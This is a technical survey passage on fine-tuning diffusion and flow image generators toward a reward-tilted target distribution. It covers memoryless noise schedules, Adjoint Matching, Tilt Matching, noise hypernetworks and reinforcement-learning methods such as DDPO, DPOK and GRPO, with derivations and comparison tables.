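Domingo-Enrich and colleagues propose a simpler solution, which is to add enough noise during generation for the finished sample to be independent of the starting noise. They call such a process memoryless. For the linear path, which blends a share t of the image with a share 1 − t of noise, their memoryless noise schedule is

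σ(t)² = 2(1 − t)/t

This gives σ = 14 at t = 0.01, 4.2 at t = 0.1, 1.4 at t = 0.5 and 0.5 at t = 0.9. The large early noise erases the influence of the starting point, and the noise then falls to zero as the sample nears its final form.

Running the process backwards shows why this works. In general, the reverse of a generative process depends on the score, and so on the data. Dandapanthula and Boffi show that with exactly this amount of noise, the score cancels from the reverse process, leaving

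drift = −X/t, with the same noise σ(t)

which does nothing except shrink a finished image and add noise to it. At time t, the result has the same distribution as the blends used in training, namely tX_1 plus independent noise of standard deviation 1 − t. At t = 0, nothing of the image is left. Since the forward and reverse processes describe the same trajectories, the starting noise carries no information about the image that generation will produce.

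For diffusion models, the same recipe recovers the sampler from the original 2020 denoising diffusion models (DDPM). Developers have since largely moved to noiseless samplers, so they have to add the noise back for fine-tuning.

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove two different results about necessity. One gives the exact condition for a schedule to be memoryless, which many schedules satisfy. On the linear path, for instance, multiplying σ² by any positive constant still leaves the finished sample independent of the starting noise, because independence requires only that the noise grow fast enough as t approaches zero. *Physics-Constrained Fine-Tuning of Flow-Matching Models for Generation and Inverse Problems* (2025) uses a family of schedules scaled this way to make training more stable.

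The other result singles out σ² = 2(1 − t)/t as the only schedule that allows developers to fine-tune with noise and then sample with any noise level, including none, by the standard formulas. With this schedule the optimal control is

u* = σ × (score of the noised tilted distribution − score of the noised base distribution)

Fine-tuning therefore produces the same network that ordinary training on samples from the tilted distribution would, so every sampler that works for an ordinary model also works for the fine-tuned one. To sample without noise, the developer adds σu*/2 to the base velocity.

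The word "only" depends on the standard conversion formulas. Dandapanthula and Boffi's proof of the h-transform gives the same noiseless sampler, with velocity b_0 + σu*/2 where b_0 is the base model's velocity, for any schedule that makes X_0 and X_1 independent. But with a scaled schedule, the intermediate samples no longer look like blends of noise and tilted images, so the usual relation between velocity and score fails and the developer must track the control separately. When X_0 and X_1 are dependent, even this conversion is unavailable.

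Domingo-Enrich and colleagues illustrate the theory with a one-dimensional flow model. Fine-tuning it with constant noise produced visibly wrong distributions, whereas fine-tuning with the memoryless schedule reproduced the tilted distribution. Their text-to-image experiments provide less evidence about the size of the bias, because they ran their algorithm, Adjoint Matching, only with memoryless noise.

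### How large the bias is for other schedules

Dandapanthula and Boffi solve the Gaussian case for any schedule on the linear path. If the base model's outputs have standard deviation s, the squared correlation between the starting noise and the output is

ρ² = exp( −∫ σ(t)² / ( (1 − t)² + s²t² ) dt )

For constant noise, the integral works out to πσ²/(2s). With a linear reward, the outputs then move by a fraction 1 − ρ² of the distance that the tilted distribution requires:

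| Noise level σ | s = 1 | s = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 4% |
| 1 | 79% | 15% |
| 2 | 99.8% | 47% |
| Memoryless | 100% | 100% |

A constant noise level of 2 causes almost no bias along a single direction of modest spread. But real data vary much more in some directions than in others. With the same noise, a feature that varies ten times as widely moves less than half as far as it should, so the reward has too little influence on the features in which outputs differ most.

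A larger reward would compensate in this linear example, but it does not work in general. Dandapanthula and Boffi use the reward r(x) = −k|x − a|², which favours outputs near a. For s = 1, write D = 2k(1 − ρ²). The controlled optimum moves the mean a fraction D/(1 + D) of the way to a, and its variance is

(1 + D(1 − ρ²)) / (1 + D)²

At reward strength k = 1, the tilted distribution (ρ = 0) has a mean 67% of the way to a and a variance of 0.33. If the starting noise and the output have a correlation of ρ = 0.8, the mean moves only 42% of the way and the variance is 0.43, so the outputs are too far from a and too spread out. Raising k to 2.78 brings the mean back to 67%, but the variance falls to 0.19, so the outputs are too similar. Provably, no schedule that leaves a correlation recovers the tilted distribution at the intended reward strength.

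This bias makes fine-tuning too conservative. In the Gaussian analysis, estimating h from only a few samples has the opposite effect, so the two errors can partly offset each other in practice.

### The cost of infinite noise

In the memoryless schedule, σ is infinite at t = 0, so any implementation has to change it there. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues shift σ(t) slightly to avoid dividing by zero, and others cap it.

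In theory, leaving out the noise during the first step has little effect. If a sampler takes 50 equal steps, the first ends at t = 0.02, and the squared correlation ρ² is 0.0004 for outputs with s = 1 and 0.04 for outputs with s = 10, so even the wide direction moves 96% as far as it should. The omission matters more if the schedule is also scaled down. For s = 1, halving σ² raises ρ² to 0.02, and cutting σ² to a tenth raises ρ² to 0.46, although both schedules would be exactly memoryless if they ran from t = 0.

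The finite number of steps is a bigger problem. Near the start, the drift pulls samples toward zero at a rate of about 1/t, so a step longer than t overshoots zero, and one longer than 2t makes the error grow. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) therefore calls for smaller steps as well as clipping. It also argues that so much early noise directs training effort to nearly random states, where the reward provides little guidance. It derives a version of the training loss for other schedules.

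In continuous-time theory, the amount of noise should make no difference to the images that the base model produces. But in experiments by Domingo-Enrich and colleagues, the base model's ClipScore was 24.2 with memoryless noise and 28.3 without. After fine-tuning with their strongest reward setting, the scores were 30.6 and 31.7, respectively.

The gap affects the target as well as image quality. The control cost measures departures from the base process that the computer simulates, and that process was noticeably worse than the noiseless sampler people would use. Even a perfect solution of the discretised control problem would therefore tilt the output of the worse sampler, and converting the result to a noiseless sampler would introduce a further approximation. Using less noise reduces these numerical errors but brings back the dependence on the starting point that the schedule was designed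 to remove.

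## Algorithms that train toward the tilted distribution

Even with the memoryless schedule, training algorithms have to estimate the optimal control from samples. They differ mainly in what they need from the reward. Researchers have rarely measured how close the trained models come to p*.

### Adjoint Matching

The most direct way to solve the control problem is to run the sampler, compute the total cost and differentiate it through every sampling step. This takes a lot of memory, and Domingo-Enrich and colleagues note that many researchers have found it unstable. An earlier alternative fits the control by least squares to estimates of the optimal control, weighting the current samples so that they represent the target distribution. The variance of those weights grows exponentially with the dimension, which rules the method out for images. Adjoint Matching also fits the control by least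 squares, but without the weights.

On the linear path, one round of training has three steps. The model in training has velocity v, the base model has velocity v_base, and each time step has length δ.

1. Starting from random noise, sample trajectories from the current model with the memoryless schedule:

   X_{t+δ} = X_t + δ( 2v(X_t, t) − X_t/t ) + √δ σ(t) × fresh noise

2. Follow each trajectory backwards, computing a vector ã called the lean adjoint. It starts at ã_1 = −∇r(X_1)/β, and each step back is

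   ã_{t−δ} = ã_t + δ Jᵀ ã_t

   where J is the matrix of derivatives of the base model's drift, 2v_base(x, t) − x/t, at X_t.

3. Treating the trajectories and ã as fixed numbers, adjust v to reduce the sum over time steps of

   | u(X_t, t) + σ(t) ã_t |², where u = (2/σ)(v − v_base)

At t = 1, −ã points in the direction that increases the finished image's reward fastest. The backward pass converts this into a direction for each partly generated sample. Different trajectories through the same point give different directions, and the least-squares fit averages them.

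In the earlier bell-curve example, where r(x)/β = cx, every trajectory gives the same answer, ã_t = −ct/(t² + (1 − t)²), which is exactly the −∇log h in the formula for the optimal control. The velocity therefore rises by

c(1 − t) / (t² + (1 − t)²)

at every position, and the outputs move by c, as the tilted distribution requires.

### Why a shorter equation has the same optimum

The full adjoint a is the gradient of all future cost with respect to the current position, including the cost of the control itself. It satisfies

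da/dt = −(∇b)ᵀ a − (∇u)ᵀ ( u + σa )

where b is the base drift. Adjoint Matching drops the last term, so it never has to differentiate the control with respect to position.

At the optimum, the control at any point equals the average of −σa over the trajectories through that point, so the bracket u + σa averages to zero there. Since the equation is linear in a, removing a term with zero average leaves the average of a unchanged, and the same control remains a solution.

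The argument also works in reverse. If a control equals the average of −σã, the missing term averages to zero, so ã and a have the same average. The control then satisfies the condition for the original problem, which only the optimal control satisfies. The two versions therefore have the same optimum, but they give different updates during training away from it.

This result identifies the only stationary point of training but does not prove that training reaches it. *Weighted Adjoint Matching* points out that gradient descent on a loss with frozen targets may fail to reduce the loss or to converge. Training a real network can also stop at a different point, because the network's finitely many parameters cannot change the control in every direction.

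Adjoint Matching needs a reward with a gradient, which excludes pass-or-fail checkers. It also needs fresh trajectories from the current model in every round, and its derivation assumes that pretraining was perfect.

### Image experiments

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues tested the method on a flow model that generates 512 × 512 images from text. The reward was ImageReward, a network trained on human ratings, multiplied by λ = 1/β. Each run used 40,000 training prompts, and the evaluation used 1,000 others. All methods had roughly the same running time.

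Two of the baselines, DRaFT and ReFL, maximise the reward without a KL penalty. DRaFT differentiates the reward through the last K sampling steps, and ReFL through a single step. A third baseline is a version of DPO for diffusion models. The table gives averages over three runs with noiseless sampling. HPSv2 is a preference model not used in training, and diversity is the average perceptual distance between images for the same prompt.

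| Method | ClipScore | HPSv2 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28.3 | 17.9 | 56.5 |
| DRaFT, last step | 31.0 | 24.4 | 27.4 |
| DRaFT, 40 steps | 30.1 | 24.1 | 36.5 |
| ReFL | 30.1 | 23.1 | 32.7 |
| DPO | 27.8 | 17.3 | 54.1 |
| Full adjoint, differentiating the simulated steps, λ = 12,500 | 29.3 | 19.7 | 53.4 |
| Full adjoint, solving the equation for a, λ = 12,500 | 29.5 | 21.3 | 48.4 |
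| Adjoint Matching, λ = 1,000 | 31.4 | 23.3 | 43.1 |
| Adjoint Matching, λ = 12,500 | 31.7 | 24.5 | 37.2 |

At the stronger setting, Adjoint Matching equals the best baseline on HPSv2 with much more diversity. This result is useful in practice, but it gives little evidence about whether the model reached p*. The two full-adjoint methods and Adjoint Matching at λ = 12,500 have the same exact optimum, yet they ended with HPSv2 scores of 19.7, 21.3 and 24.5, so at most one of them can have reached it.

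The nominal targets were also extreme. At λ = 1,000, an advantage of 0.01 in ImageReward multiplies an image's odds by about 22,000. Nobody knows what samples from such a distribution would look like for this base model, and none of the reported metrics shows how far the trained model was from it.

Closeness is easier to check on small problems. In the one-dimensional example from the previous section, the method reproduced the tilted distribution. *Weighted Adjoint Matching* adds a two-dimensional test, with a base model that has two equally likely modes, one narrower than the other. The reward favours points near the horizontal axis. Under the exact tilt, the narrower mode's share rises with the reward, from 50% towards a limit of 59%. Adjoint Matching followed the theoretical curve of mode share against average reward at moderate tilts. At strong tilts it favoured the narrower mode more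 than the exact tilt does, possibly because of optimisation errors.

### Noise in the gradient

Algorithms with the same optimum differ partly in how noisy their updates are. *A unified perspective on fine-tuning and sampling with diffusion and flow models* compares them by splitting each least-squares loss into two parts. One part measures the distance between the model and the average of its regression targets. The other measures how much the targets scatter around that average. The scatter does not affect the expected gradient, but it makes gradients from small batches noisier.

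For Adjoint Matching, the scatter is at most

(S²/2) × average of |∇r(x)|²/β² over the base model's outputs

provided that the base density is strongly log-concave, meaning that it has a single peak and falls off at least as fast as a bell curve of standard deviation S. In the earlier example with a linear reward the scatter is zero, which is why one trajectory was enough.

The rivals in this comparison are score-matching losses, which learn the score of the tilted distribution from samples of it. To put all the methods on the same footing, the analysis weights every loss so that its first part corresponds to a path KL. With this weighting:

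- Conditional score matching, the standard loss for training diffusion models, has infinite scatter because its targets blow up at both ends of the path.
- Target score matching, which uses the gradients of the base log-density and of the reward, also has infinite scatter, from the noise end.
- Novel score matching, a weighted mixture of the two, has finite scatter.

Other weightings make the infinite cases usable but probably lose the link to path KL. Score matching also requires samples from the distribution that training is meant to produce. Developers can use the current model's samples instead, but no theorem guarantees that the process converges to p*.

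An image model has many separate modes, so the assumption behind the bound for Adjoint Matching fails. A plausible but unproven argument for applying the bound anyway is that trajectories spend most of their time near one peak or another, where the density is locally log-concave.

The same work fine-tunes the image generators Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion 3 with Adjoint Matching, using 10,000 training prompts and 100 validation prompts. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, noiseless sampling gave better ImageReward and HPSv2 scores for a given level of diversity, while memoryless sampling gave better ClipScores. For Stable Diffusion 3, memoryless sampling did slightly better overall. The two samplers are equivalent in theory, so these differences come from approximation errors. The experiments plot quality against diversity and do not estimate the distance to p*.

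### A control cost that changes over time

*Weighted Adjoint Matching*, from October 2026, penalizes the control more heavily early in generation, when the model determines an image's broad features, and less heavily later, when it fills in details. This requires only a small change to the algorithm, dividing the regression target −σã by a weight w(t). A constant w gives ordinary Adjoint Matching.

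However, a varying weight changes the target. Suppose the KL weight is β₀ until time T and β₁ afterwards. The late stage is an ordinary control problem starting from X_T, and its best achievable score is β₁ log h(X_T), where h(X_T) is again the average of exp(r(X_1)/β₁) over the base model's trajectories from that point.

For the early stage, this score acts as the reward, so the distribution of X_T is tilted by h(X_T) to the power β₁/β₀. The late stage then tilts the outputs by exp(r/β₁) and divides by h(X_T), its normalising constant. Together, the two stages give

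optimum(x) ∝ p(x) exp(r(x)/β₁) × average of h(X_T)^(β₁/β₀ − 1) given X_1 = x

The last factor equals 1 if β₀ = β₁. Otherwise it generally varies between outputs, and the optimum is not the tilted distribution. As β₀ goes to infinity, the factor becomes the average of 1/h(X_T), which is the starting-noise bias with X_T in place of X_0. The method is thus designed to bring back the bias that the memoryless schedule removes, but from a later starting point.

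In the bell-curve example, when T = 0.5 and β₀ is ten times β₁, the outputs move 55% as far as they would under the tilt at β₁.

The method aims to raise the reward without shifting probability between kinds of output. In the two-mode test, a very high early penalty preserved the balance between the modes when it lasted until t = 0.5 or later. A penalty that ended at t = 0.25 had little effect, because the modes had not yet separated.

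A second experiment used brightness as the reward for a model that generates handwritten digits. Adjoint Matching reached an average brightness of 0.176, with 18.0% zeros and 3.4% ones. The weighted version reached 0.180, with 10.5% zeros and 9.1% ones. The weighted version therefore achieved a better trade-off between reward and class balance on small problems where researchers can count the classes.

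### Many small tilts

Reward gradients are unavailable for many checkers and take a lot of compute for large preference models. *Tilt Matching for Scalable Sampling and Fine-Tuning* (Potaptchik, Lee and Albergo, 2025) avoids them by increasing the tilt gradually. A parameter τ rises from 0 to 1, and the target at each stage is proportional to p(x) exp(τr(x)/β). The method then needs a rule for how the model's velocity should change as τ increases.

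The flow-matching velocity at x averages X_1 − X_0 over the pairs of image and noise that blend to x, and tilting the images reweights this average:

v_τ(x, t) = average of [ (X_1 − X_0) exp(τr(X_1)/β) ] / average of exp(τr(X_1)/β)

where both averages are over the base model's pairs. Differentiating the quotient gives

dv_τ/dτ = (1/β) × covariance of X_1 − X_0 and r(X_1), given X_t = x

with the covariance taken at the current tilt. If the higher-scoring images that could have produced a noisy blend tend to lie in a certain direction, the velocity turns that way. In the bell-curve example, the covariance works out to c(1 − t)/(t² + (1 − t)²), the same correction that Adjoint Matching finds from the reward gradient.

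To estimate the covariance, the algorithm generates finished samples from the current model, scores them and blends them with fresh noise. It then fits the next velocity to

v + (Δ/β) r(X_1) (X_1 − X_0 − v)

where Δ is the increase in τ. This uses only reward values and finished samples, with no backward pass through the sampler.

The increase has to be small because the covariance changes as the tilt grows. The corresponding rule for probabilities changes each output's probability at a rate of p_τ(x)(r(x) − average reward)/β. In the three-output model from earlier sections, with β = 0.25, the exact tilt leaves the rejected output A with a probability of 1.8%. Applying the rule in one step gives −50%, ten steps give 0.9%, and a hundred give 1.7%.

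An implicit version of Tilt Matching removes this error. It looks for the velocity v_new at which

average of exp(Δr(X_1)/β) ( v_new − (X_1 − X_0) ) given X_t = x

is zero, which is the exact condition for a step of any size. Weighting the ordinary flow-matching loss by exp(Δr/β) has the same solution, but Potaptchik and colleagues prove that for small steps its gradients are at least as noisy. Small steps remain useful with either version, since a large Δ lets a few high-scoring samples dominate the estimate.

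The remaining weakness is that errors accumulate across stages, because each stage depends on how well the previous network fits its own tilted distribution. The method therefore needs an accurate base velocity. It also needs new samples and a new fit at every stage.

Potaptchik and colleagues did measure closeness to the target, though not for images. They used a Lennard-Jones system, a cluster of particles that attract each other at a distance and repel each other when close. The base distribution described the cluster at a high temperature, and tilting lowered the temperature. Because a formula gives the target density up to a constant, they could compute the effective sample size, which is 1 for a perfect match and near 0 when a few samples carry almost all the weight. For 13 particles, Tilt Matching scored 0.51, compared with 0.23 and 0.10 for two earlier methods. For 55 particles, the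 calculation required too much computation, and Tilt Matching had only a small lead on the other measures.

The experiment with Stable Diffusion 1.5 is harder to interpret. At λ = 1, Tilt Matching and Adjoint Matching have the same target, p*. The base model's average ImageReward was 0.19. Adjoint Matching raised it to 0.22 and Tilt Matching to 0.45, with stated uncertainties of about 0.07. Unless the difference is due to chance, at least one of them missed the target. The rewards alone are not enough to tell which, because a model that misses p* can have an average reward above or below that of p*.

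One could answer this question using samples from the base model alone. The average reward under p* is the average of r exp(r/β) over base samples, divided by the average of exp(r/β) over the same samples. At such a mild tilt, a few hundred images per prompt should give a usable estimate.

Potaptchik and colleagues consider it an advantage that Tilt Matching needs no reward multiplier. But Adjoint Matching with λ = 100 reached an ImageReward of 0.79 at almost the same diversity as Tilt Matching with λ = 1, so the comparison does not show that Tilt Matching offers a better trade-off between reward and diversity.

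### A test with a known answer

Pachebat, Conforti and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Tilting for Diffusion Fine-Tuning*, arrived at essentially the same method independently. They divide the tilt into N equal parts and update the score instead of the velocity:

new score = old score + (1/(Nβ)) × covariance of ∇log q(x_t | X_1) and r(X_1), given X_t = x_t

Here q(x_t | X_1) is the density of the noisy sample x_t given the finished sample X_1. The formula leaves out terms of order 1/N².

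Their test uses a base model with two round modes centred at (−2, 0) and (2, 0), each with variance 0.5 in every direction. The reward is four times the vertical coordinate. The exact tilt moves the centres to (−2, 2) and (2, 2) and changes nothing else. They ran the method with 20, 50, 100 and 200 tilts, generating 1,000 samples for each tilt, and concluded that it recovered the target in every case.

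Their table of results does not support this conclusion. The negative log-likelihoods are between 6.3 and 7.2 and the squared errors in the mean are between 1.6 and 2.2, and neither improves steadily as N grows. A model that matched the target would score about 2.8 on the first measure and close to zero on the second, while an unmodified base model would score about 6.8 on the first and, averaging over the two coordinates, 2.0 on the second.

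A perfectly tuned model would get the same two numbers if the evaluation mistakenly compared it with the base distribution, so the table doesn't show whether the tuning succeeded or changed nothing. The test would also be easy to pass, since both modes move by the same amount and keep their shares. The two-mode test in *Weighted Adjoint Matching* is more demanding because the shares have to change by a known amount.

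### Tilting the starting noise

Some image generators turn noise into a picture in one to four steps. Developers usually train them to imitate a slower diffusion model. Such a generator is a fixed function g that maps a noise field z to an image g(z), with no long random trajectory to control. In *Noise Hypernetworks*, Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2025) leave g unchanged and alter the distribution of z.

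If the new noise density is proportional to noise(z) exp(r(g(z))/β), then for any set S of images,

P(g(z) in S) = (1/Z) × average over ordinary noise of [ exp(r(g(z))/β) if g(z) is in S, else 0 ]

= (1/Z) × average over x from p of [ exp(r(x)/β) if x is in S, else 0 ] = p*(S)

The second line holds because g(z) has distribution p when z is ordinary noise. The proof does not require g to be invertible, but z must contain all of the generator's randomness. At the optimum, the ratio of new to old noise density depends on z only through g(z), so the KL divergence between the noise distributions equals the KL divergence between the output distributions.

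To approximate this noise distribution, Eyring and colleagues train a small network f that shifts each noise field to z + f(z). The exact KL divergence from ordinary noise is the average of

½|f|² + trace(J) − log|det(I + J)|

where J is now the matrix of derivatives of f. They keep only ½|f|², which is accurate if f changes slowly. If moving z by one unit changes f by at most L < 1, the error is at most −log(1 − L) − L for each dimension of the noise. With L = 0.1, this is 0.005 per dimension, or up to 54 in total for 10,000 dimensions.

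The shortcut changes the optimum because, without the other two terms, the best f moves each noise field separately to the nearby point that best balances reward and distance, and nothing keeps the fields spread out. For example, with g(z) = z in one dimension and the earlier reward r(x)/β = −(x − a)², minimizing the simplified loss gives the correct mean but a variance of 0.11, compared with 0.33 for the exact tilt. For a linear reward, it gives the exact tilt. The shortcut is therefore accurate when the reward mostly shifts the noise, but gives too little variance when the reward narrows its distribution.

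Eyring and colleagues trained on about 70,000 prompts with a combination of four reward models. They evaluated the results on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether images show the requested objects in the requested numbers, colours and positions. For comparison, the table includes ReNO, an earlier method that optimises the noise separately for every image.

| Generator | Unchanged | With the noise network | With ReNO |
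|---|---|---|---|
| SD-Turbo | 0.49 (0.2 s) | 0.57 (0.3 s) | 0.63 (20 s) |
| SANA-Sprint | 0.70 (0.2 s) | 0.75 (0.3 s) | 0.81 (30 s) |
| FLUX-schnell | 0.68 (0.7 s) | 0.72 (0.9 s) | 0.76 (40 s) |

The noise network achieves about half, or slightly more, of ReNO's improvement in a small fraction of the time per image. Training requires reward gradients and a backward pass through the generator, which is practical when the generator has only one step.

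Fine-tuning SANA-Sprint itself on the same rewards lowered its GenEval score from 0.70 to 0.67 with one-step generation and from 0.73 to 0.62 with four steps, whereas the noise network raised the four-step score to 0.77. Leaving the generator unchanged therefore seems to protect against some reward hacking. But GenEval measures how often images are correct, so it would not detect the loss of variety that the simplified penalty can cause.

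## What reinforcement learning of image generators reaches instead

*GARDO* (He, Ye et al., 2025) describes reinforcement learning as the predominant way of aligning image generators with human preferences, either through policy gradients or by differentiating the reward directly. The optimum of these methods is generally not the tilted distribution. Some have no KL term, while others apply it at every sampling step, approximate the likelihood or the value function, or train a noisy sampler and deploy a noiseless one.

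### Methods with no KL term

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, introduced denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO). Each denoising step draws the next state from a bell curve whose mean the network computes, so the probability of a step has a simple formula even though the probability of a finished image does not. DDPO applies the policy-gradient identity to the steps:

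gradient of the average reward = average over trajectories of [ r(X_1) × sum over steps of ∇log q(next state | current state) ]

Reinforcement learning maximizes only the average reward, so the optimal model produces only top-scoring images. This holds for any starting noise, because a flexible enough network can turn any noise field into a top-scoring image.

Two experiments by Black and colleagues show what this objective can lead to. When the reward was the size of the compressed image file, the model eventually produced only high-frequency noise. In another experiment, the prompts asked for a certain number of animals, and the reward came from a vision-language model's description of the picture. The generator learned to write the number in the image instead of drawing that many animals, for example "sixx ttutttas" above a picture of eight turtles. Black and colleagues manually chose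 the last checkpoint before each model deteriorated. They cite a 2022 suggestion by Gao and colleagues that a KL penalty may be empirically equivalent to early stopping.

In one idealised case, early stopping gives the tilted distribution. If training changes each output's probability at the rate q(x)(r(x) − average reward), then after time τ the model is p(x) exp(τr(x)) / Z, which is the tilted distribution with β = 1/τ. Ordinary gradient ascent follows a different path. If the three-output model from earlier sections has one adjustable logit per output, gradient ascent raises the logit of B faster than that of C, because B appears more often. By the time the pass rate reaches 73%, as it does under the tilt at β = 1, the ratio of B to C has risen from 1.5 to 1.75. At a pass rate of 98.2% the ratio is 3.85, and with unlimited training the model produces only B. Early stopping limits how far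 the model moves, but the direction it moves in depends on the parameters and the optimiser.

DRaFT (*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, 2023) and ReFL also lack a KL term, so their nominal optimum is the same as DDPO's.

### A penalty on every step

Fan, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *DPOK*, add a KL penalty to the policy gradient. They argue that for images it makes sense to penalise only the output KL. They cannot compute it, so they penalise the KL divergence between the fine-tuned and pretrained models' next-step distributions, summed over all steps. This sum is the path KL when the distribution of starting noise is fixed. DPOK uses the original DDPM sampler, which is close to memoryless, so the optimum of this objective should be close to p*.

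The algorithm, however, does not follow the exact gradient of its objective. Changing an early step also changes which intermediate images the model reaches, and therefore how large the later penalties are. The exact gradient has a term for this effect, which Fan and colleagues drop to save computation, reporting that the rest works well in practice. Without it, a fully flexible model settles where every step satisfies

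q(next | current) ∝ p(next | current) × exp( Q(next)/β )

where Q is the average reward that the fine-tuned model goes on to earn. The tilted distribution requires the soft value instead, which is Q minus β times the KL divergence still to come.

In the earlier two-step version of the three-output model, the first step chooses between {A, B} and C. At β = 0.1, the second step almost always picks B over A, so both branches have an average reward near 1. The first step therefore keeps the base model's odds of 4 to 1, giving 80% B and 20% C. The tilted distribution has 60% B and 40% C because it also accounts for the extra KL from avoiding A.

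The omission also matters in the bell-curve example with r(x)/β = −k(x − a)² and a memoryless schedule. Training settles on a distribution whose mean has moved a fraction 1 − 1/√(1 + 4k) of the way to a and whose variance is log(1 + 4k)/(4k). At k = 1, the mean moves 55% of the way and the variance is 0.40, compared with 67% and 0.33 for the exact tilt. Early steps steer too little because later steps can correct most errors, and the truncated gradient leaves out the penalty for those corrections.

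DPOK's published settings weight the reward by 10 and the KL penalty by 0.01, so β = 0.001. This nominal tilt is as extreme as Adjoint Matching's at λ = 1,000. Fan and colleagues stopped single-prompt training after 20,000 samples. For the prompt "A dog on the moon", subtracting a learned baseline from the reward raised the final ImageReward from 0.86 to 1.51. A baseline reduces noise in the gradient estimate without changing its expected value, so the run without it must have ended far from its optimum. Early stopping probably provided much of the regularisation here too.

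Flow models need another step before policy gradients can work, because a noiseless sampler has no step probabilities to differentiate. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) converts the ODE into an SDE with the same distribution at every time, and trains with only 10 sampling steps. DanceGRPO likewise adapts GRPO to flow models. *Neighbor GRPO* (2025) gives the noisy step that such methods use:

next state = noiseless step − σ²/(2(1 − t)) × predicted noise + σ × fresh noise

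where σ² is the variance of the noise added in that step. The middle term cancels the spreading caused by the fresh noise.

This conversion preserves the distribution at every time for any σ, but it does not make the sampler memoryless. A tiny σ leaves the starting-noise bias almost intact. Using few steps adds to the problem. Suppose a sampler with 10 equal steps follows the memoryless schedule but adds no noise in its first step. The squared correlation between starting noise and output is then 0.012 for outputs with standard deviation 1 and 0.55 for those with standard deviation 10. With a linear reward, the direction with standard deviation 10 moves only 45% as far as it should.

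*AdaGRPO* (2026) gives the GRPO objective for flow models. For each prompt, GRPO generates a group of images and standardises their rewards within the group. This standardisation alone changes the optimum. GRPO then multiplies each standardised reward by a clipped probability ratio and subtracts β times the per-step KL. The update treats the images, which come from the previous version of the model, as fixed, so its gradient omits the same term that DPOK's does. With β = 0, which He and colleagues use as a baseline, nothing ties the optimum to the base model.

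### Approximating the likelihood or the value

Reward-weighted regression generates images, weights each by exp(r/β) and trains on them with the ordinary denoising loss. Black and colleagues object that this loss only bounds the log-likelihood, so the procedure maximises the reward very approximately. This objection matters for networks of limited capacity, but a network that minimised the weighted loss exactly would produce the current distribution reweighted by exp(r/β), as with the weighted flow-matching loss in Tilt Matching.

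Each round of training reweights the model from the previous round, so n exact rounds produce p(x) exp(nr(x)/β) / Z. The tilt grows until training stops, although outputs with equal reward keep their original relative probabilities.

In *Reward Score Matching*, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026) describe DiffusionNFT, which trains the velocity directly, as a form of reward-weighted regression. If nothing keeps it close to the base model, its tilt should therefore also depend on the number of rounds. They put ReFL in a related family, reward-weighted likelihood training, whereas He and colleagues group it with methods that use the reward's gradient.

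VGG-Flow also fits the velocity to a target, but computes the target from the reward's gradient. From a half-finished sample it predicts the finished image m, which is the average of all the images that could have produced that sample, and uses the gradient of r(m). The exact optimum uses β log h instead, where h is the average of exp(r/β) over those images. In the bell-curve example with r(x)/β = −(x − a)²,

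log h = −(m − a)²/(1 + 2v) + a term that does not depend on m

where v is the remaining variance of the finished image. With v = 1 at the start of generation, the approximation makes the gradient three times too strong. The error disappears as v goes to zero.

VGG-Flow weakens the guidance at noisy times, which reduces the error but does not restore the exact target. It also trains a small network to correct the error, but Lee and colleagues found the correction negligible.

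| Method | Objective | KL term | Noise in training | Implied optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO | Average reward | None | Fixed variance at each step | Top-scoring images only |
| DRaFT, ReFL | Average reward, using its gradient | None | Does not affect the optimum | Top-scoring images only |
| DPOK | Average reward minus KL | Per step, with part of the gradient missing | DDPM, close to memoryless | Each step tilted by the average later reward |
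| Flow-GRPO, DanceGRPO | Standardised reward, with clipping | Per step with the same omission, or none | Same distribution at every time as the ODE | As for DPOK, plus any starting-noise bias; top-scoring images if β = 0 |
| DiffusionNFT | A form of reward-weighted regression | Depends on the anchor | Not part of an idealised regression loss | A tilt that grows with each round, unless anchored |
| VGG-Flow | Base velocity plus reward guidance | Implicit in the target | None | An approximate tilt, with errors at noisy times |

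### One loss, several optima

Lee and colleagues show that policy gradients, several GRPO variants and VGG-Flow all reduce to one regression problem. DiffusionNFT is closely related but does not reduce to it exactly. In the theory, the optimal score is

s* = s_base + ∇V/β

where V is the soft value of a half-finished sample. Each method replaces ∇V/β with an estimate Ψ and minimises, over sampled times and states,

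C₁ × ( |s − (s_base + γΨ)|² + C₂ × |s − s_previous|² )

Here s_previous is the score before the current update, and γ, C₁ and C₂ are weights that depend on the method and usually on time.

Policy-gradient methods obtain Ψ from reward values alone. They multiply the finished image's reward by the random noise added at a given step. The average of this product points toward noise that tends to precede high rewards, and by Stein's identity it is proportional to the gradient of the average later reward. Lee and colleagues call this an unbiased estimate of the value gradient, in contrast to estimates that differentiate the reward of a predicted image. But the value here is Q, the average later reward, not the soft value. The two have the same gradient only if the remaining KL penalty does not depend on the current position.

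If the network can fit every time step, C₁ doesn't change the optimum, and neither does C₂, because its term vanishes once the model stops changing. Both affect the speed of training, and C₁ also determines which errors remain when the network can't fit every step. The weight γ, which TempFlow-GRPO makes proportional to the noise in each step, does change the optimum. Multiplying the guidance by γ acts like dividing the KL weight β by γ at that time, and a KL weight that varies over time generally gives a distribution other than p*, as with Weighted Adjoint Matching.

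Bias in Ψ also shifts the optimum, whereas variance only makes it harder to reach. Under a limited budget, reducing one can increase the other. In a two-dimensional test where the exact guidance was known, Lee and colleagues found that biased estimates from partial rollouts could be more accurate than unbiased ones from full rollouts. Their redesign of TempFlow-GRPO spends more samples on the early, noisy steps, where a picture's content takes shape. It reached a GenEval score of 0.97 five times faster than the original, but this does not establish that it came close to p*.

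### Training with noise and deploying without it

Policy-gradient methods train a noisy sampler, but users generally prefer a noiseless one because it is faster and more consistent. For an exact base model, the two produce the same distribution. After fine-tuning they may differ, because the network may no longer give the score of the distributions it generates. The memoryless schedule guarantees a correct conversion from the noisy sampler to the noiseless one only at the exact optimum of the KL-penalised problem, so it gives no guarantee for DDPO.

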